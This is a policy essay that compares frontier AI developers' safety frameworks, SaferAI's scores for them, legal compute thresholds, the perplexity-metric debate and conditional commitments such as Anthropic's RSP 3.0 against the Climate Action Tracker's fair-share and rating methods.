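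Two frameworks can share an element and still differ greatly in how much they demand. METR quotes the thresholds for biological and similar weapons side by side. The table simplifies six of them and leaves out the alternative triggers that some have.

| Threshold | Whom the model would help | What that person could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, medium | An expert with a doctorate | Develop a known threat |
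| Microsoft, high | Someone with a scientific or technical education | Develop and deliver a known threat |
| Anthropic, 2025 version | Someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain a weapon and use it |
| OpenAI, High | A novice with basic relevant training | Create a known threat |
| G42 | Someone with introductory biology | Develop a biological weapon |
| Magic | A non-expert | Make a viable pandemic agent |

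A model has to be more capable to enable a non-expert to succeed than to give an expert some help, so it would probably reach Microsoft's medium tier well before Magic's threshold. A developer whose threshold takes effect late can release more dangerous models before its own rules require anything. The middle rows are harder to order because their wording for how much help counts varies between "significantly" and "meaningful".

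### SaferAI's assessment of twelve frameworks

The most detailed grading comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from an earlier proposal by Campos and colleagues, which adapts risk management from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking.

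The criteria fall into four areas, each worth a quarter of the total. Within each area, the team gave more weight to the criteria it considered more important:

- **Identification:** how the company finds risks and works out how they could lead to harm.
- **Analysis:** how much risk it accepts, and what measurements trigger which safeguards.
- **Treatment:** security, protection against misuse, and checks that these still work.
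- **Governance:** who decides, who can challenge the decision, and who audits it.

Each criterion receives a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance. Two more checked all the scores for consistency. The team published the reasoning for every judgement, more than 100,000 words in all.

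| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
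| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that adopted the strongest provision on each criterion from any framework. It would score almost three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow practices from banks and airlines. It is narrowest in analysis, where even the best provisions are weak and the necessary methods may not exist yet. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leaders in capability. Those companies may have useful practices that others could adopt, or they may make bold promises more easily because they face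 less pressure to carry them out.

Some provisions are missing almost everywhere:

| Provision | Result |
|---|---|
| A process for finding kinds of risk that nobody has listed | Eight companies score 0%, four score 10% |
| A limit on acceptable risk that outsiders could check | Every company scores below 25% |
| Numerical standards for safeguards against misuse | No company scores above 10% |
| Measures against losing control of a model | Median score of 6% |
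| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | Every company scores 0% |
| A senior executive responsible for risk | Nine companies score 0% |

Missing limits on acceptable risk are the biggest obstacle to judging how demanding a target is. xAI says it wants to prevent harms such as an attack that kills more than a hundred people or causes over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither company says what probability of such harm it would accept, so nobody can tell which standard is stricter.

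Small differences in the scores mean little. Stelling and colleagues concede that reasonable evaluators could disagree about some passages, and the governance scores in their tables and discussion differ by up to four points for the same company. SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came third. The ranking also depends on what a tracker counts. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that considers much more than frameworks, gives Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

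The documents have also changed since they were scored. The scores cover Anthropic's policy from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI listed Z.ai as having no framework, but Z.ai has since worked with the safety group Concordia AI on one for models with public weights (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks, but that these still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

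### Good documents and weak practice

One objection to grading documents is that a company can write a good document and still act badly. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although its framework promised to share test results. A company can also take careful precautions and publish little about them. Public grading may even encourage companies to make impressive promises for the sake of their reputation.

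They reply that the criteria cover things a company should put in writing. Regulators and customers can't rely on a precaution they have never heard of, and a framework is supposed to let outsiders hold a company to its word. They looked only at frameworks, not research papers or model cards, because a framework is a lasting commitment, while a paper may describe an experiment the company has since dropped.

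The reply is a good defence of the low scores, since a company that scores zero for audits has not promised any, whatever it does in private. The reply is much less convincing for high scores, because the method checks whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process works. A company could earn credit for setting a threshold too high to catch anything, or for hiring auditors who lack the skill to find problems. Anthropic ranked first, yet a METR researcher who spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of its internal systems for monitoring AI agents found several new vulnerabilities.

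### Why a score is not a risk estimate

The criteria measure how closely a framework resembles good practice in other industries, so Anthropic's 34 percent would not be a probability even if every company did exactly what it wrote. The Climate Action Tracker instead starts with a limit on warming and works out what emissions would keep within it. Nobody has worked out which set of safety practices would keep the risk from AI below a given level.

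Adding up criteria can also hide a serious gap. A framework with excellent governance but no protection against model theft could score the same as one that is mediocre throughout, even though thieves could take the first company's model and remove its safeguards. The score also leaves out how dangerous a company's models are. Cohere has the weakest framework, but it is not among the five capability leaders, and its models may well pose less risk than OpenAI's, whose framework scores four times as high.

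The same problem affects the thresholds inside the frameworks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, point out that developers usually measure what a model can do and add safeguards when it passes a certain level. Because developers don't measure the risk itself, they can't say how much the safeguards reduce it or whether the reduction is enough.

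### If every developer did this

The "if everyone did this" test has no established AI version, but a tracker could already use it to examine single clauses without numbers. Meta's framework, for example, applies its strictest threshold only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If every developer adopted that rule, it would restrain only the first to reach a dangerous capability, because after one release, no later model would be unique. A promise to let outsiders test safeguards passes more easily, since it works just as well when everyone makes it.

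Anthropic's current policy is well suited to this kind of test. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic rewrote the policy mainly because catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has a separate section of recommendations for the whole industry. A tracker could assess what would happen if every developer followed those recommendations, and if every developer did only what Anthropic promises to do on its own.

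A label like the climate one would need numbers. It might say that if every developer followed a certain framework, the chance of a catastrophe over ten years would be between 1 and 5 percent. To calculate that, a tracker would have to know the chance of severe harm from one developer that followed the framework, and how the risks from several developers combine. If the risks were independent and equal, the combination would be simple:

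chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − one developer's chance)ⁿ

Here n is the number of developers, multiplied by the number of years. The table uses invented chances for twelve developers.

| One developer's chance per year | All twelve, one year | All twelve, ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 11% |
| 1% | 11% | 70% |

A risk that looks tolerable at one company can therefore be intolerable if every company accepts it. A 1 percent annual chance of catastrophe may sound small to one company, but if all twelve accepted it, at least one catastrophe within ten years would be more likely than not.

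Real risks are not independent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, distinguishes three ways losses can accumulate. Many users may depend on the same supplier. One cause may hit separate systems at once, such as a trick that defeats every model's safeguards or a flaw in software that nearly all AI agents use. Agents from different companies may also interact and cause harm that none would have caused alone. Developers run several families of models that fail in different ways, which helps limit the spread.

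These links can lower or raise the total. If all the danger came from a single cause, the yearly chance in the last row would stay at 1 percent instead of rising to 11 percent, but all twelve developers would fail together. Harmful interactions could push the total above the result of any calculation that treats the companies separately. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that even a single company's framework rarely explains how to combine its different risks, or whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

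### What risk models can supply

Researchers have begun to estimate some of the missing numbers. In a pilot study, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, showed experts which hacking problems an AI model could solve and asked how that changed the odds of a real attack. The later cybersecurity study extended the idea to nine kinds of attack, from ransomware to the disruption of infrastructure, and estimated the yearly damage from each:

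expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises each of these four numbers by 20 percent, the expected damage more than doubles, to about $104 million. A test that measured only the chance of success would miss most of the increase.

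Murray and colleagues first estimated the damage attacks would do without AI, then asked how AI models at different skill levels would change each factor in that estimate. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one kind of attack, and AI models simulating experts supplied estimates for the rest. In seven of the nine cases, the AI systems available at the time raised the expected damage. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and the simulated experts tended to predict less danger than the human ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and published them so that critics could see which assumption they disagreed with.

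In principle, a tracker could put a framework's safeguards into such a model and compare the expected damage with and without them. This is most realistic for cybercrime, which has a long record of past attacks and financial losses. Ziosi and colleagues note that loss of control over AI has no such history, and that quantifying such risks can create false precision.

Another approach is to ask experts about the world as a whole. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts about 24 risks over the next five years. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments carried on as they were. With "pragmatic mitigations", they still gave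 five risks more than a 10 percent chance, and all 24 more than 5 percent.

The two scenarios are the closest existing equivalent to the tracker's warming ranges, because they describe what might follow from different levels of precaution. Saeri and colleagues call the figures summaries of belief, not measured frequencies. Averages of this kind could show roughly how much the world stands to gain from more caution, but not whether Anthropic's rules are safer than OpenAI's, because the scenarios don't distinguish between companies' frameworks.

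Even with better estimates, someone would still have to decide how much risk is too much. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation the regulator, rather than the airlines or manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

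## Whether every actor should meet the same standard

An aviation regulator can hold every airline to the same accident limit, but climate negotiators rejected a uniform standard from the start. The 1992 UN climate convention gives countries "common but differentiated responsibilities" because they differ greatly in how much they contributed to the problem and how much they can afford to spend on solving it. Anyone rating AI developers has to choose between these two approaches when a start-up and OpenAI release comparable models.

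### Principles for sharing a burden

Researchers have turned four main ideas about fairness into formulas. In formulas based on responsibility, countries that emitted more in the past must cut more. In those based on capability, richer countries must cut more. Formulas based on equality give every person an equal right to emit, so a country's allowance is proportional to its population. Formulas based on cost try to give each country the same economic loss relative to its GDP. Some formulas also account for need and exempt the poorest countries.

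The results can differ greatly. In a hypothetical world of two countries, total emissions must not exceed 60 units a year. Country A has a quarter of the people, emits 80 units a year and grew rich by burning coal. Country B has the other three-quarters of the people and emits 40 units.

| Formula | Country A may emit | Country B may emit |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to current emissions | 40 | 20 |
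| Equal emissions per person | 15 | 45 |
| Responsibility for past emissions | 5 | 55 |

Every row adds up to 60. But if each country picks the formula that suits it best, A emits 40, B emits 55, and the total is 95.

### How the Climate Action Tracker built its ranges

When the Climate Action Tracker began in 2009, it rated targets only against countries' fair shares. Climate Action Tracker's *Comparability of effort* describes the method it used until August 2021. The analysts did not choose a principle. They built a range for each country from published research:

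1. They collected more than 40 studies from the literature behind a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, and added calculations of their own. They kept best estimates that fitted a 1.5°C or 2°C limit.
2. They rescaled each study so that its starting emissions matched the tracker's data. For Ethiopia in 2010, the tracker had about 100 million tonnes, while one of its modelling tools had almost 240 million.
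3. They sorted the results into seven categories: responsibility; capability or need; equality; equal cumulative emissions per person; responsibility, capability and need together; capability and cost together; and "staged" approaches, in which countries take on different duties at different stages.
4. Within each category, they kept only values between the 10th and 90th percentiles. They then dropped the most lenient and the most demanding category for that country, and the rest formed its range.
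5. They split the range into sections, each with a warming label.

The ranges were wide. Singapore's range for 2030 ran from roughly what it emitted in 2000 to less than zero, and it could get below zero only by paying for emissions cuts abroad.

Different countries' most lenient fair shares usually come from different principles, so together they add up to more than the world can emit. The analysts therefore split each country's range. To find the dividing lines, they added up the demanding ends of all the ranges, then the lenient ends. They located the 1.5°C and 2°C pathways between those two totals and marked the same relative points in each national range.

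In the two-country world, the demanding ends add up to 25 and the lenient ends to 95. The limit of 60 is halfway between these totals, so each country's mark is halfway along its range, at 22.5 for A and 37.5 for B. If A promised to emit 35, it could point to a formula under which this is fair. The tracker would still have rated the promise "Insufficient", because the total would stay within the limit only if B emitted less than its mark.

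### Why the tracker added a second benchmark

By 2021, global emissions had kept rising and the remaining allowance had shrunk. Climate Action Tracker's *Redefining climate action* explains that many fair-share formulas still let some countries emit at high levels, although every country now had to move towards zero. For example, The Gambia, Ethiopia and Kenya earned good fair-share ratings with level or rising emissions. By contrast, many rich countries' fair shares required cuts so steep that Climate Action Tracker considered them highly unlikely or unviable at home.

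The tracker therefore added the least-cost pathways, which show what should happen inside each country's borders. The fair share now shows how much of the world's effort a country should be responsible for, wherever the cuts take place. A rich country that can't cut enough at home should pay for cuts elsewhere, and a poor country whose pathway is stricter than its fair share should receive help.

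### Ethical choices inside the formulas

Dooley, Holz and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical choices behind quantifications of fair contributions under the Paris Agreement*, argue that building a range from many studies still takes sides, but less visibly. Someone has to decide which studies to include, how far back to count emissions and what to discard as extreme. The group, which includes the philosophers Henry Shue and Peter Singer, reviewed sixteen studies that calculate fair shares and found that ten were presented as neutral. They criticise the Climate Action Tracker for removing whole ethical positions as statistical outliers and for blending principles that contradict each other.

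They mainly criticize grandfathering, which gives countries allowances in proportion to their current emissions, as in the top row of the table. They call it "morally perverse" as a principle of fairness because it rewards those who polluted most. Few studies defend it openly, but staged approaches often begin with it and phase it out. If that row is removed from the example, A's range shrinks to between 5 and 15, B's becomes 45 to 55, and the halfway marks move to 10 and 50. Including grandfathering had more than doubled A's fair share without requiring any argument that A deserved it.

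The tracker's 2021 revision addresses part of this criticism by giving all seven categories equal weight and using the middle 90 percent of the weighted results, so it no longer drops entire categories. But it still includes staged approaches and still combines different principles into one range. Dooley and colleagues want analysts to state their values, keep contradictory principles separate and leave the choice to political debate. A tracker could do this by publishing a separate rating under each principle, but it would then no longer give a single verdict. A blended range can still support one strong conclusion. If a pledge is more lenient than every formula in the collection allows, none of them justifies it.

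Dekker, Hof and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets*, found that ethical choices matter most for near-term emissions allowances. They estimate that fair shares would require between $0.5 trillion and $7.4 trillion in cross-border finance in 2030. Pelz (2025) proposes that governments explain their decisions at each stage of such a calculation, from interpreting the principles to presenting the results.

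### How a late start lowers the bar

A formula that rejects grandfathering can still reintroduce it through the starting point. Most studies draw a path from a country's current emissions down to its fair level, since no country can cut its emissions overnight. *Effect of discontinuous fair-share emissions allocations immediately based on equity* (Robiou du Pont, Dekker and colleagues, 2025) shows that this rewards countries for past inaction, and rewards them more each time researchers update the path.

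A hypothetical country emits 100 units a year and has twenty years to cut its emissions in a straight line to its fair level of 20. It has pledged to emit 80 in 2030. In the meantime it makes no cuts, and analysts redraw the path every five years.

| Path starts in | Fair allowance for 2030 | Pledge exceeds it by |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 40 | 40 |
| 2020 | 60 | 20 |
| 2025 | 80 | 0 |

After ten years without any cuts, an inadequate pledge has become a fair one.

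Robiou du Pont and colleagues instead set each country's emissions allowance at its fair level from the start. Under their formulas, the United States, Canada and Australia have allowances below zero before 2035. They don't expect these countries to stop emitting by then, because a country can meet its allowance partly by paying for cuts abroad. When they ranked G20 countries by the gap between pledge and fair share, allowing a twenty-year transition rather than an immediate start improved the rank of Canada and Australia by nine places each, and of the United States and South Korea by eight.

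One drawback of their method is that it rates most countries as either in line with 1.5°C or worse than 4°C, so a government in the worst group gets little credit for a moderate improvement. Still, their criticism applies to any tracker that updates its benchmark to match where actors now stand. If an AI tracker gave each developer three years from its latest assessment to reach good practice, no developer would ever be late, because each new assessment would reset the deadline.

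### What could justify different standards for AI developers

No published tracker appears to apply fair-share formulas to AI developers, though their principles could roughly carry over. Under the responsibility principle, companies whose earlier releases made the technology more dangerous might be expected to do more. Under the capability principle, so might those with the most money. But the formulas divide a fixed total, which AI safety doesn't have, and extra caution at Google can't make up for a dangerous release by a small developer. Fairness between companies is therefore a good reason to share out costs, but not to accept more danger from some of them.

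Some differences between developers might still affect what standard each should meet. The most obvious is what their models can do, because a model that can't help someone build a weapon doesn't need safeguards against it. The number of users matters for common harms such as bad medical advice, but one user may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Revenue indicates what a company can afford but not how dangerous its models are.

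A company that publishes a model's weights can't monitor every user or recall the model later, so it makes more sense to require stricter tests before release than to require monitoring or recall. National laws place different duties on companies, which may explain why two companies publish different documents, but they don't change how much harm someone could do with a given model.

### The cut-offs in current law

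Legislators have mostly used two of these differences, capability and size, and they use the computing power that went into training as a stand-in for capability.

| Law | Training compute | Company size |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | No minimum |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the duty to publish a framework |
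| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $100 million spent on training compute |

The EU's compute threshold is one-tenth of California's. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold poses a systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, taking into account their abilities and number of users. The law exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk. New York later replaced its spending test with a revenue test like California's.

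Under California's rule, a start-up with $20 million in revenue could train a model as capable as OpenAI's without having to publish a framework for it.

### One limit, different procedures

The case for a single standard is that a small developer's model can do as much harm as a large developer's. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous even if the company behind it has only thirty employees. It may be more dangerous than a large company's model, because a small company has fewer people to guard the weights and less to lose from a scandal. Attackers can also choose which model to use, so if small developers were exempt, attackers could seek out their models.

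Those who favour differentiated standards can point to fixed costs. If a full assessment of dangerous capabilities costs $5 million, that is 0.05 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 25 percent for one that earns $20 million. Rules that only the largest companies can afford would leave the technology to a few of them, which many people consider a danger in itself. Some good practices also suit only large organisations. A board committee on risk or a separate internal audit department would add little at a firm small enough to work in one room.

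These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because one is about how much danger the public should face and the other is about procedure and cost. A tracker could hold every developer to the same limit on risk and vary the procedure according to what the developer's models can do. A developer could stop at simple screening tests for weapons knowledge unless its model passed them, in which case it would need the full assessment, however small the developer. A public institute could run the tests for developers that couldn't afford a full assessment. In 2021, the Climate Action Tracker similarly separated what has to happen in a country from who should pay for it.

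### The AI Safety Index and Mistral's objection

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 Index applies one standard to very different companies. The institute gave its reviewers grading scales that describe absolute performance, "regardless of company size or geography". It chose companies partly by the strength of their models, but also included at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia.

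The Institute explained China's binding laws, local regulations, technical standards and draft rules to help reviewers interpret the evidence. A reviewer used to Western companies might otherwise take a missing policy document as proof of a missing safeguard. The Institute also summarized the EU's code of practice and state laws in California, New York and Illinois for them. None of this material changed the grading scales.

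Chinese developers did not receive high marks despite this context, and DeepSeek failed. The Institute wrote that the ratings of DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own safety leadership, and that leaving long-term safety to government guidance amounted to "complete passivity". The fairness of that criticism depends on whether the grade measures adequacy or effort. A safeguard protects the public equally well when the law requires it, so it should count in full towards adequacy. But it is much weaker evidence of effort, because the company had no choice.

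Mistral, the French developer that came last, had a different complaint. It told Axios in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the Index penalises open-source work. Mistral publishes its models' weights so businesses can adapt the models and add the controls they need. It also argued that outside scrutiny of open models is a check on the few companies that otherwise decide in private what is safe.

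The complaint applies to at least one of the 37 indicators, which covers whether a developer prevents customers from disabling safeguards through fine-tuning, or further training. A company that has published its weights has almost no way to prevent this. But it can still publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and arrange outside tests before release. Openness ought to help with another indicator, which covers support for independent research, including through access to models. Z.ai also publishes weights, but it answered the Institute's survey and scored higher than Mistral, which did not answer it.

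Axios notes that the Institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. A panel more sceptical of that risk might have judged preparations for superhuman AI less harshly, but it would still have found that Mistral had no published framework.

Mistral's point about added controls holds for businesses that want them, but someone planning an attack would use the same freedom to remove controls. A fairer test of open models would keep the limit on harm and measure what a model can do after skilled testers have tried to strip its safeguards. This would account for users' ability to modify open models, though it might set a harder standard for Mistral.

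### The search for a common measure of capability

Duties that grow with capability require a measure of capability that works across companies. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when it learns from a huge collection of documents. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain about the next word fragment as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and that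 OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76.

Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits on 30 November, with safeguards before each step up.

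Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute as a metric because it reflects the gains developers keep making from the same computing power, which a count of operations misses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate metric and quotes a commentator at METR who makes this argument.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own curve, but objected to using loss as the basis for a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves by earning rewards for good results. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, lists the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index.

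| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on the index. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

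Kaplan's other two objections concern how companies would respond to a limit on loss. A developer could shift its loss by changing how it organises training or formats the test. The limit would also push companies to put more of their effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

OpenAI and Anthropic each calculate loss on their own private code, so the same figure can mean different things at each company. According to oaoage, Kaplan accepts comparisons only of how steeply the curves fall. Like comparing a model with its predecessor, this shows how fast each developer is improving but not which is ahead. An outside body could solve this by scoring every model on the same secret text, but the score would still leave out reinforcement learning.

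The two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Kaplan says Pachocki wanted limits based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, and favours placing outside evaluators inside companies. Anthropic also created its own index, so the index would need the same outside scoring before it could be used to set duties for rivals.

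A tracker that uses several measures could assign each model the strictest duties that any measure indicates. If the limits were a loss of 0.89 and an index score of 145, GPT-4.5 would cross the loss limit and o3 would cross the index limit. A developer would then gain little by shifting effort from one stage of training to the other.

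## Commitments that depend on others or are later changed

A conditional commitment applies only if others act in a stated way or provide support. For example, limits of the kind OpenAI has proposed would take effect only if its rivals accepted them too. Anyone comparing developers' progress therefore has to decide how much credit to give for a promise that may never take effect, and faces a similar decision when a developer rewrites a promise before its deadline.

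### Conditions on aid and on rivals

Many developing countries, including Mexico, make an unconditional climate pledge for what they will do alone and a larger, conditional one for what they would do with foreign money or technology. Until August 2021, Climate Action Tracker rated the unconditional pledge by default and showed the conditional one beside it. If a country had made only a conditional pledge, the analysts rated it one category lower than an unconditional pledge of the same stringency. For example, a target that would otherwise have been rated "2°C compatible" was rated "Insufficient".

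The current method has no such automatic penalty. For a country that can expect outside support, Climate Action Tracker compares the conditional target against the least-cost pathway, and compares what the country promises to do with its own resources against its fair share. If a country has no conditional target, the analysts use the unconditional one and encourage the government to write a conditional target that states the support it needs.

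When a country makes a target conditional on aid, other countries can see how much of the cost they would have to cover. A country that makes its target conditional on rivals' conduct, however, could afford to act but won't do so alone. Before the Copenhagen summit, the European Union promised to cut its emissions by 20 percent between 1990 and 2020, and offered 30 percent if other developed countries made comparable commitments. It never adopted the larger target, although its emissions in 2020, a pandemic year, were about 30 percent below the 1990 level anyway.

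When AI developers attach conditions to their commitments, the conditions mostly concern what rivals do. The nearest equivalent to an aid condition would be a start-up's promise to test its models fully for weapons risks if a public institute paid for the tests, and an assessor could treat that leniently. The tracker's old one-category penalty is a better fit for a large company that will act only if its competitors do. No published tracker appears to have applied that penalty to AI developers.

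A flat penalty is crude, however, because some conditions are much more likely to be met than others. Suppose a developer has eight rivals, and each has an independent 70 percent chance of adopting strong safeguards. A promise that applies if at least one rival adopts them is almost certain to take effect, while a promise that requires all eight to adopt them has about a 6 percent chance.

### How four developers treat their competitors' conduct

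OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic have all written frameworks under which they may require less of themselves depending on what a competitor does. The table uses the 2025 frameworks of the first three and Anthropic's current policy.

| Developer | What it may do | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lower the safeguards it requires for a dangerous capability | A rival has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
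| Google DeepMind | Leave some of its own protocols unadopted | Other developers have not adopted similar ones |
| Meta | Keep a model out of its strictest tier | Other means of causing the same catastrophe already exist |
| Anthropic | Continue without the strong safety argument it recommends to the whole industry | Rivals are close behind, and at least one lacks strong safeguards |

OpenAI put the most restrictions on its exemption. It must confirm that the rival's release has changed the risk, announce the adjustment, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. The last restriction doesn't guarantee adequate safeguards, since a company with poor safeguards can still be more protective than a rival with none.

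Google DeepMind's clause is broader. It covers the framework's protocols in general and doesn't specify how similar other developers' protocols must be or how many developers must adopt them. Meta's "uniquely enable" test doesn't mention competitors, but a rival's release can still lower Meta's obligations. Meta also promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable", so that promise depends on Meta's own business as well.

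The Summer 2026 Index from the Future of Life Institute concluded that all four companies had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause deployment or development, or add other protections, if a model neared a threshold before safeguards were ready. A reviewer for the Institute thought the company had since effectively voided that pledge. Reviewers also objected to OpenAI's freedom to adjust its requirements, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

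The same panel gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade of the nine companies, a B-, because it was still the most detailed. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its finding doesn't cover what the companies did that autumn.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic's change drew the most criticism because the company had promised the most. Gallagher calls its earlier policy the strongest safety commitment any leading developer had made. In the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. In version 2.2, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic replaced that commitment in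 version 3.0, in February 2026.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable, whatever rivals do | Carry out the company's own plans, and recommend stricter measures for the whole industry |
| If safeguards are not ready | Do not train or deploy the model | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
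| Future safeguards | Standards tied to each capability threshold | An argument that the risk is low, with no fixed list of controls |
| Regular reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months on all public models and some internal ones |

Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. According to Gallagher, Kaplan told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

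The old promise was never absolute. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and it had warned that it might relax key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. Under version 2.2, however, the default was to stop, and the company would have had to justify an exception. Version 3.0 reverses this. Anthropic now promises to delay only in the first two of these three situations:

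| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs |
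| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

These promises don't cover a close race in which one competitor is careless. Suppose Anthropic and three rivals are all about to finish highly capable models, and two of the rivals have excellent safeguards. The first promise doesn't apply because Anthropic is not clearly in the lead, and the second doesn't apply because the third rival is careless. Anthropic would have no duty to delay, even if its own safeguards were worse than those of the two careful rivals.

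Uncertainty has the same effect, because both promises to delay apply only when there is clear or strong evidence about competitors. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies. A policy could instead require a delay unless there was strong evidence that a rival was both close and careless.

Other parts of version 3.0 have no such conditions. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against people who want help making known chemical or biological weapons, and to publish its Risk Reports whatever its competitors do. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for its safety work, though it calls these "not hard commitments". A tracker would do better to rate the conditional and unconditional promises separately, because a single rating for the whole policy could miss the unconditional ones or give the conditional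 ones too much credit.

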